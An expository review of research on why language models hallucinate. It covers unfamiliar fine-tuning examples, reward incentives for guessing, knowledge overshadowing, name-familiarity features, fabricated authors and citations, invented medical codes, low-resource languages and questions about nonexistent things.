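In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning, rather than pretraining, determines a language model's default output on unfamiliar inputs. If a fine-tuning question concerns something the model didn't learn in pretraining, linking the question to its answer is hard. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, which leads it to produce what they call a blind guess.

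The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. A trivia question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

One experiment used two copies of the same model, both fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For the first copy, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, this was true only of familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first copy's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C. The copies' training differed only in the unfamiliar examples, which is good evidence that these examples determine what a model falls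 back on when a question is unfamiliar.

Trivia questions gave a similar result. One copy of the model learned only from correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second copy, Kang and colleagues replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that reply increasingly often instead. A third copy saw "I don't know" just as often in training, but with randomly chosen questions, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a test question was familiar. To learn when to abstain, the model therefore needed training examples that paired "I don't know" with questions it couldn't answer.

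Fine-tuning a model on correct answers to questions it can't answer trains it to give specific answers without any basis. This may help explain why Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered accuracy. But the measure of unfamiliarity used with Llama 2 doesn't isolate sparse data, because a model can fail a multiple-choice question when the reasoning is hard, even if its training text covered the subject well.

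### How rewards determine the default

In their experiments with reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3.

For a random guess among four options, *p* is 0.25 and the average score is −1.75. Guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining also loses 3 points, but worse if abstaining scores 0. As questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned models penalised for abstaining guessed more often, and the others abstained more often. All of them had learned to abstain before this stage, so those that guessed could have abstained.

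When abstaining scores zero, answering improves the expected score only if *p*, the probability of being right, is above 0.6. When abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right makes answering the better choice. For example, a random guess at a birthday scores −2.99 on average, slightly better than −3. Evaluations that give no credit for abstaining create the same incentive to guess.

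Longer answers are harder to reward because someone has to check every fact. Developers often score them with a second model, called a reward model, but it can also default to misleading scores when answers are unfamiliar. In one test by Kang and colleagues, every unfamiliar example in a reward model's training data was a correct answer, and the model then tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were. When the unfamiliar examples were all incorrect, it tended to rate unfamiliar answers as incorrect.

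They used this to make a more cautious reward model for short biographies and plot summaries. They trained it on text written by Llama 2, so subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to Llama 2, which made many errors about them. The reward model therefore learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They trained a second reward model on text by GPT-3.5, which could be right about subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2. The table shows the average share of true claims in the text Llama 2 then produced.

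| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sample answers only | 47% | 45% |
| With the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| With the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the cautious reward model mainly reduced the number of false facts, without reducing the number of true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model fine-tuned only on sample answers described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. After training with the cautious reward model, it called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still not quite right but contains much less invented detail.

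### A visible hedge or a specific falsehood

When an image classifier gives ten classes 10% each, the probabilities show that it has no useful answer, but a language model's user normally sees only the text. Even if the model gives A, B, C and D equal probability, it prints one letter. On an unfamiliar open question, it may default to a name or a date, written as fluently as a correct answer. Training on examples answered with "I don't know" can make the model's uncertainty visible in its text, but a model trained only on specific answers is unlikely to express it.

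Even a language model's probabilities may not show uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. At first the models learned only how common each birthplace or employer was and predicted those frequencies for everyone, which is the best constant answer for each kind of fact. This stage lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen.

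This differs from the multiple-choice experiment, where Llama 2's probabilities became more even on unfamiliar questions. The training data may explain the difference. Half of the multiple-choice fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar, so spreading the probability evenly reduced the loss on them. Zucchet and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same people, so once a model had learned about those people, training no longer rewarded uncertain predictions.

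The blind-guess account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, but Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar. For example, a question may name an obscure scientist and a famous university. The university can still produce a strong signal, and the model may base its answer on that signal.

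## How common facts displace rare ones inside a model

When a question is only partly unfamiliar, the model's wrong answer is often the right answer to a related, more common question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the term overshadowing for this effect, in which a fact that appears frequently in the training data displaces a related fact that appears rarely. In one of their later examples, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. "North Korea" strongly influenced the answer, while "singer" had too little influence.

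An overshadowed answer depends on what is in the question, and the training text may well contain the right answer. Overshadowing therefore differs from the default predictions that image classifiers give when an input contains almost no useful information.

### Prior odds against evidence

Suppose a training set mentions two people called Maria Keller, a skier in 900 passages and a chemist in 100. A model then reads a prompt about Maria Keller whose wording is four times as likely in a passage about the chemist. Bayes' rule multiplies the counts by the evidence:

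chemist : skier = (100 × 4) : (900 × 1) = 400 : 900.

The chemist's probability is 400/1,300, or 31%. She becomes the more likely of the two only when the evidence favours her by more than nine to one.

This reasoning would be sound, because the skier is the right answer for 69% of such prompts. But if the model always gives the likelier answer, all of its errors will affect people asking about the chemist.

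If a prompt instead mentions "the chemist Maria Keller", that evidence might favour the chemist by a thousand to one, which should give her a probability of 99%. The experiments on overshadowing mostly concern questions like this, where the wording is enough to settle the answer but the model gives it too little weight.

### Why training favours the common case

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains the underweighting with an example. If the training text contains a thousand statements that brand A's shoes are red for every one that brand B's are blue, a model can predict the colour almost perfectly while ignoring the brand.

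Training would put little pressure on the model to learn the brand, because doing so would barely reduce the loss. A model that gives red a probability of 1,000/1,001 for every shoe has an average loss of about 0.008 on the colour word, so learning the brand can reduce the loss by at most that much. If the two brands appeared equally often, a model that ignored the brand would have an average loss of 0.69, nearly ninety times as much.

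Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens. Common and rare statements shared most of their tokens but differed in a short distinguishing part and in the ending. The researchers then prompted each model with the distinguishing part of a rare statement and recorded how often it gave the common ending. They divided this by how often the model gave the same ending when it was correct. For ratios of common to rare statements between 2:1 and 100:1, the result followed

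*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where *P* is the ratio and α and *P*₀ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The line must flatten eventually, because a model can't give the wrong ending more than 100% of the time.

The rate also rose as the shared text got longer relative to the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven tokens distinguishes singers from other famous people. Similarly, when GPT-4o was asked briefly about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive, but it answered 50% when the prompt described the box at greater length.

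More surprisingly, common statements overshadowed rare ones more in larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb rare patterns into common ones. This need not conflict with the better recall that Kandpal and colleagues found in larger models. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, even the smallest model in the random-token experiment, with 160 million parameters, could memorise its whole training set. Extra capacity therefore could not help in that experiment, though it can when a model is trained on a web-sized collection.

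The curves fitted to random tokens also predicted overshadowing in models fine-tuned on invented facts in English, with an average relative error of 8%. If the true rate was 50%, for example, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%. But some of these tasks do not isolate overshadowing. In one, the training data placed five unrelated events in Dubai for every one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer Dubai whatever the event. A model that had learned nothing about individual events would also answer Dubai, because it was the most common location in the training data.

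Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, ran a better-controlled test of frequency. They invented 50 pairs of people, with the two people in each pair sharing four facts and differing in a fifth. They then further trained only the last four layers of three existing models, varying how often one of the shared facts appeared with one person rather than the other. Mentioning that fact in a question shifted the model's preference towards the person it had appeared with more often, even though it was true of both.

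The shift varied a lot between models. It rose from 0.01 under the most even exposure to 0.56 under the most uneven in Ministral-3, from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, and from almost zero to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. These are differences in log probability per token, so the most uneven exposure multiplies the relative probability of a token by about 1.75 in Ministral-3 and about 1.07 in Llama-3.2. Uneven exposure alone can therefore bias an answer, but in at least one of these models the bias would change the answer only if the alternatives were already almost equally likely.

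### Errors on facts the model can state

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same kind of error in larger models. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and a fact that rules out one of them. A question might describe a physicist who taught at a university but did not formulate special relativity, and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as options. Models that follow the association between physics and Einstein wrongly choose Einstein.

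When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have favoured it.) With profiles of both scientists in the prompt, no configuration had an error rate above 3.4%, and six of the eight made no errors. So the models could compare the scientists but had trouble recalling and applying the relevant facts from memory.

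Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both of these simpler questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. On a high reasoning setting, its overall error rate fell from 24% to 6%.

Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of questions, with fame measured mainly by Wikipedia traffic and page length. GPT-5.2, on its high setting, got 8% of those questions wrong and 14% of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations link a person to a specific institution, award or field. That is plausible, but they could not count such links in the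 companies' private training data.

Tong and colleagues studied these associations by blanking out individual keywords in the same kind of question. Blanking out one keyword could change the model's preference considerably, but the average change was similar in questions the model got right (0.50) and wrong (0.45), so strong associations do not cause errors by themselves. Two keywords favoured opposite answers more often in questions the model got wrong (19.3% of keyword pairs) than in those it got right (13.7%). This difference fits the idea of competing associations, but it is too small to explain most errors.

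Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by their apparent cause. On the scientist questions, they attributed 35% to distraction by a competing association and 43% to missing knowledge. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, the shares were 11% and 37%, and another 48% came from wrong facts to which the model assigned high confidence. The comparison is rough because the sorting rules differed between the two sets. The scientist questions were also designed to provoke distraction, so it may not be as common in ordinary use.

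### Features for known and unknown names

If a model could detect that a name is unfamiliar, it could abstain instead of answering from a more common association. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that some models compute such a signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

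Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-name features also responded more often to the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, which suggests that these features track what the training text covered.

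Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

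The features also affected how the model looked up facts. Some components in later layers copy information from a name to the place where the answer begins, and they drew less on unknown names than on known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them draw less on a known name too. The effects on refusal were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes to the features were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state at that point. For comparison, the experiments changed random features by the same amount.

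The researchers had found these features in the version of Gemma that was only pretrained, so fine-tuning seems to have attached refusals to an existing signal. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions.

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal appears to be the default. Features that respond to names in general activate an unknown-name feature, and the chat format itself activates features for being unable to answer. Familiar names and questions with known answers suppress these features. One hypothesis is that many hallucinations occur when this suppression goes wrong. A familiar name could turn off the refusal even though the model has no record of the fact being asked about, and the model would then answer with something related.

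### Who wrote the paper?

Asking a model who wrote an academic paper is a useful test of both overshadowing and plain ignorance, because papers range from famous to almost unread. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dreaming Up Authors* on 9,108 papers in eight sciences, drawn from 1.92 million and spread over 13 bands of citation counts. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. They then compared the true list with the model's list and measured error as the share of distinct names that appeared in only one. If a paper is by A, B and C and the model names A and D, three of the four names appear in only one list, so the error is 75%.

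For papers with at most two citations, all three models had errors above 98%. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the error was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's error was still above 90% for papers with 129 to 256 citations, and fewer than 2% of the papers in the full dataset have more than 256.

Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in training text, so Zhong and colleagues also searched two large open text collections for paper titles together with their first authors. The average number of matches rose with citations and was close to zero for papers with four citations or fewer. Each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third, even with field, year, title length and number of authors held constant. However, the prompt required a list of names, so the error rates are probably higher than those of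 an assistant that can abstain.

The invented names followed the patterns of the academic literature. Surnames that a classifier labelled Chinese made up 16.2% of the names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones. For single-author papers, the models listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented. Both patterns would be expected from a model that replaces missing names with a typical author list.

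### Reading prevalence from the internal state

Zhong and colleagues could not inspect the three commercial or very large models internally, so they used two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's state at the last token of the question, before it began to answer, and fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from that state. On papers not used for fitting, the *R*² was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.59 for Mistral. Predictions from the title alone reached only 0.13, so the models' states contained information about the paper that was not in its title.

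Average error was lower for papers that this formula predicted would be cited more. It fell from 99% in the lowest tenth to 84% in the highest for Qwen, and from nearly 100% to 88% for Mistral. Statistically, the predicted citation count accounted for 67% of the link between citations and errors in Qwen and 52% in Mistral.

Such a formula is called a probe. It can show that a model's state contains information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The breakdown into percentages assumes that nothing else affects both the probe's reading and the errors. However, a good memory of a paper might both raise the reading and improve the answer, and the prevalence signal would then be a by-product of that memory.

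To test for an effect, Zhong and colleagues computed the average difference between the models' states for papers answered correctly and for papers answered wrongly. They then shifted the states towards the wrong-answer side on 50 papers that each model normally got right.

| | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Error without alteration | 10% | 36% |
| Pushed in a random direction | 30–48% | 48–52% |
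| Pushed along the probe's citation direction | 58% | 64% |
| Pushed towards wrong answers | 70% | 82% |

A push of this size harms the answers in any direction, so the random directions are the right comparison. The citation direction did only 10 points more harm than the most harmful random direction in Qwen, and 12 points more in Mistral. With 50 papers per model, this is weak evidence that the prevalence signal affects answers. Pushing the opposite way did not restore the right authors for papers the models had got wrong. For these reasons, Zhong and colleagues do not claim that this signal is the mechanism behind the errors.

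### Absent or inaccessible

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the authorship errors come from failed retrieval. Their main evidence is a recognition test in which GPT-4o chose the right author list from four options. They corrected the scores for guessing, so 0 means no better than chance. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o scored 79% on this test, although 99% of its answers to the open question were wrong.

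Some of that score may come from clues in the options. The three false lists were names drawn at random from the same field, whereas a real team often comes from one country, so its names may look more alike. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried two harder versions. When they made each false list by replacing one author in the true list with someone from the same field, the score stayed at 78%. When the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author, the score dropped to 53%.

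Even the harder versions can reveal the answer. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the false lists are A, X, C; A, B, Y; and A, B, Z. Only the true list has the most frequent name in every position, so a model could find it with no knowledge of the paper. This usually works when a paper has three or more authors, unless all the replacements are in the same position.

Choosing among four options also requires much less information than producing the answer. The choice takes two bits, whereas a birthday takes about 8.5 and a full author list takes far more. A faint association between a topic and a surname could be enough to pick the right option. The 53% score on the least-cited papers is therefore probably an upper estimate of how often GPT-4o had useful information about the authors, and it does not show that the model had stored the full list. The case for retrieval failure is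 stronger for papers with 129 to 256 citations, because GPT-4o scored 79% on them even with collaborators as replacements, while more than 90% of its open answers were wrong.

Other methods also recover right answers from models that first gave wrong ones. *PretrainRL* reports that Llama 3 8B correctly answered 24% of the questions in PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity, but had the right answer among its most probable candidates for 49%. (Some of those will be lucky, since several guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one.) Liu and colleagues then trained models to make popular wrong answers less probable and right answers more probable. Qwen3-8B reached 49%, compared with 39% after ordinary continued training, which suggests that the popular wrong answers had been keeping the model from giving the right ones.

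Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar improvement without training. Their method hides a word in the question, computes the log probabilities of the model's answers without it, and subtracts them from the original ones. In the example of the two Maria Kellers, this removes the nine-to-one prior and leaves the four-to-one evidence, so the chemist's probability rises from 31% to 80%. The method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41% to 65% on a set of overshadowed facts about when events happened. Since the method involves no training, the information must already have been in the model or the question. But ignoring the prior is a poor general policy, since the skier was the better answer to the original prompt.

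*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors in 16 open models. But the hint also gives away part of the answer. If the first token of a birthday is "October", a random guess at the date has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, rather than 1 in 365. The result is more convincing for answers whose first token leaves many possibilities.

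The largest estimates come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models. It found that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in its test, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly. When the models could reason before answering, they failed on only 11% or 12%. The paper also found that larger models improve more at encoding facts than at recalling them, so recall failures should make up a larger share of errors as models grow. The 95% to 98% figure depends on which facts are tested, and would presumably be lower for a test about papers with two citations.

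These findings are consistent with the claim that sparse data cause false inferences, but they change the explanation of how. When a fact has few examples in the training data, the model can fail to learn it, or can learn it too weakly to outweigh a more common association. In both cases, the model answers from its prior. Failures to retrieve learned facts add to the minimum error rate that Kalai and Vempala derived.

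Reasoning before answering, or changing how the model weighs candidate answers, can help when the model stored a fact but did not retrieve it, but neither can supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored.

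## Error rates of released models on common and rare topics

Released models generally make more errors on rare topics than on common ones, as we would expect if sparse data cause false inferences. The size of the gap depends on what researchers count. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually estimate how well the data cover a topic from a proxy, such as the number of papers about it.

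### Scholarly references on 24 topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models (counting a few twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The largest topic was energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, and the smallest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The prompt also asked for no commentary, which left little room for a shorter list with an explanation.

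The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each one and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record. It gave each reference a score out of 1, which rose with matching details and fell with contradicted ones. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier would score 0.6. Smith and colleagues then had another language model score each reference for relevance to the topic, and multiplied the two scores. A low result may therefore mean that a model invented a paper, garbled a real paper's details, or named a real paper on a different topic.

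For 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to rise with the number of works on the topic, and the median rank correlation was 0.55. The smallest models recalled very little and mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics. These models had apparently learned the format of references but not which ones exist, so their answers resemble the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues described.

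Larger models also recalled less widely cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that models name a paper's authors most accurately when the paper is heavily cited.

### How size and topic combine

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

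score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), with *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19.

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has 1,222,665 works,

*z* = 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47,

and the predicted score is 0.81. For rural school dropout prevention, the middle term falls to 0.69, *z* becomes −0.64 and the score drops to 0.35. The table gives the curve's predictions for three sizes of model.

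| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Size matters more than topic in this formula. A model with a tenth of the parameters would need a topic with over 1,600 times as many works to get the same score. Size alone explains 42% of the variance in the scores, and size and topic together explain 60%. Much of the rest probably reflects how developers trained each model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but they averaged 0.32 and 0.05.

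Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout prevention, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model they tested, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Neither figure is reliable, because the largest dense model in the fit had 405 billion parameters. Raising or lowering the size coefficient by one standard error, with the others fixed, changes the second estimate to 18 or 66 trillion.

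The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its scores and the number of works was only 0.02. They attribute this to a ceiling, since nearly all its references were correct whatever the topic. The model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. If they are right about the ceiling, the low score, which is based on at most ten references, is weak evidence of how the model does on uncommon topics in general.

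### What the topic counts measure

The number of works on a topic is a doubtful measure of training data because it doesn't show how many of those works a developer collected. A topic with fewer works also has fewer right answers. To list ten papers specifically about preventing school dropout in rural areas, a model has to name nearly a third of the 32 in OpenAlex. If it names real papers about school dropout in general, it may lose marks for relevance without having made anything up. Part of the gap between topics could therefore come from a shortage of right answers.

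The study is also correlational. Larger models often have better training data too. Smith and colleagues point out that only controlled training experiments could show that topic frequency causes the difference. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment is closer to a controlled experiment, but it used a much smaller model.

Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service against human ratings, which it matched in 94% of cases. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so it probably didn't make the models look better than they were. But if it misses obscure papers more often than well-known ones, it would exaggerate the gap between topics.

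A smaller study that used no such service found a similar pattern. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders and checked all 176 references by hand. GPT-4o had invented 6% of the references on major depression, which has a very large literature. It had invented 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied less.

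Researchers can count relevant documents directly when a model's training text is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for the open model OLMo-7B with 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using the same kind of count as Kandpal and colleagues. The probability that the model recalled a fact rose with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93).

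This high correlation is for average recall at each level of frequency, and the count predicts much less well whether the model will recall a particular fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the cut-off in the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, it classified 82% of facts correctly, which is hardly better than the roughly 80% they would have got by predicting that the model would recall every fact.

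### Medical codes

One recent result seems to contradict the link between frequency and errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to match phrases in the summaries to SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts, each with a numerical code. Even when the phrases were already marked, 14% to 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the catalogue's current US edition.

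The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models made up a code for it was −0.04. Frequency therefore accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. (More specific concepts led to slightly more made-up codes, with a correlation of 0.09.)

Born and colleagues measured frequency by running commercial software over 100,000 discharge summaries and counting how often each concept came up. These counts are a reasonable measure of how often doctors write about a concept, but doctors write in words and abbreviations, and a model can learn a code only from text that includes it. MCV, MCH and RDW, which are measurements from routine blood tests, were among the phrases that most often led to made-up codes. Hospital records are full of these abbreviations, but text that also gives their SNOMED codes is presumably much rarer.

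Evidence from another catalogue supports this explanation. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs and symptoms of disease. They also searched PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and found an average of 30,903 matches per term and 1.1 per code.

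Each model got about 9% of the codes right. The best predictors of success included how often the code appeared in papers and how often curators had used the term to annotate a disease, since each annotation creates a record containing the code. When curators had never used a term, the models got its code right 0.3% of the time. Hier and colleagues tested older models on a different catalogue, so their findings don't directly explain the SNOMED result. But they do show that a term can be very common while its code, the fact being tested, is extremely rare.

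Born and colleagues' measure also leaves out most of the errors. With the phrases marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time, a nonexistent one 14% of the time, and a real code that didn't match the expected one the remaining 41% of the time. The correlation ignores this last group, which would include any errors where a common concept displaced a rare one. Some of these codes may be defensible, though. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival system, and they used its software to relabel the test documents, which they acknowledge favours their product.

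Without a search, the models typically produced a number that had the right general form but failed the built-in check on its last digit. Made-up codes almost disappeared when the researchers had the models choose from five catalogue entries found by a search, which is unsurprising because every option was a real code. The drop is also what we would expect if the models had been filling a gap in their information.

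The SNOMED result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that sparse data cause false inferences. It is stronger evidence that a subject's popularity is a poor predictor of how well the training data cover a particular fact about it. Kandpal and colleagues found the same with trivia questions.

### Languages with little training text

A model can answer a question wrongly in a language with little training text because it handles the language badly or because it lacks the fact. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with 100 questions about national population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest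 scores.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, because accuracy in English is about 30 percentage points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries, while switching to Yorùbá lowers accuracy on Nigerian questions by only 9 points, from 20%. Measured proportionally, the difference between countries is still larger, but by a smaller margin. Switching to Yorùbá reduces the number of correct answers about each country by a little under half, while asking about Nigeria instead of the United States reduces it by about 60% in English and 58% in Yorùbá.

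The language of the questions affected the strongest models less. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on Nigerian questions fell only from 28% in English to 24% in Yorùbá, and GPT-5.6's from 28% to 22%. But no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the American and British questions.

The gap affects only some topics about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model on English questions they wrote about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of those on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. Coverage of a country can therefore be partial, as it was for the Hackergame contest.

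Refusals counted as wrong answers, so these figures measure accuracy rather than hallucination. One survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so the scores depend heavily on whether a model had learned that report. A model that answered wrongly in all five languages may still have learned the fact but failed to recall it.

Besides sparse text, the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also make models do worse in some languages. Badhe and colleagues point out that it tends to break words in these languages into many small pieces, which makes them harder to learn. Similarity to a well-covered language can make up for a lack of text. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than the other three Nigerian languages, but models did less than 3 percentage points worse when asked in Pidgin because much of it is close to English. Liu and colleagues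 also found that OLMo-7B could recall some facts that were rare in a language because they were common in English. This happened mainly with facts about names, and it seemed to help languages written in the Latin alphabet most.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared how often five models hallucinated in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Rates were consistently higher in languages with less text, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the answers from the very small Qwen3-0.6B contained a hallucination. The study detected hallucinations with classifiers trained on artificial examples in each language, so some of the difference between languages could come from the classifiers.

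### Questions about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how often a model answers when it has no information at all, which none of the studies above shows clearly. It asks about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appeared in Dolma, a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. If a model gives any information about one of these names instead of abstaining, it has made a false inference, so nobody needs to look up the right answer.

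Among six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of questions on which the model failed to abstain ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Jung and Gonen asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on a low reasoning setting, whether an invented term existed, it failed to abstain only 4% of the time. The rate was 73% when they asked where the term came from or where someone discovered it, which are questions that assume the thing exists.

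Larger models did not reliably fail less often. In the Qwen 3 family, failures mostly became rarer up to 14 billion parameters and then more common. The 14-billion-parameter model failed to abstain 16% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model failed 43% of the time, when asked for the place of an invented event or work. Llama 3 70B explained the meaning of invented terms about twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B.

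This is consistent with the finding that larger models give better references, because extra parameters can't store facts about something that doesn't exist. To handle an invented name correctly, a model must have learned to abstain, which seems to depend largely on training after pretraining, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

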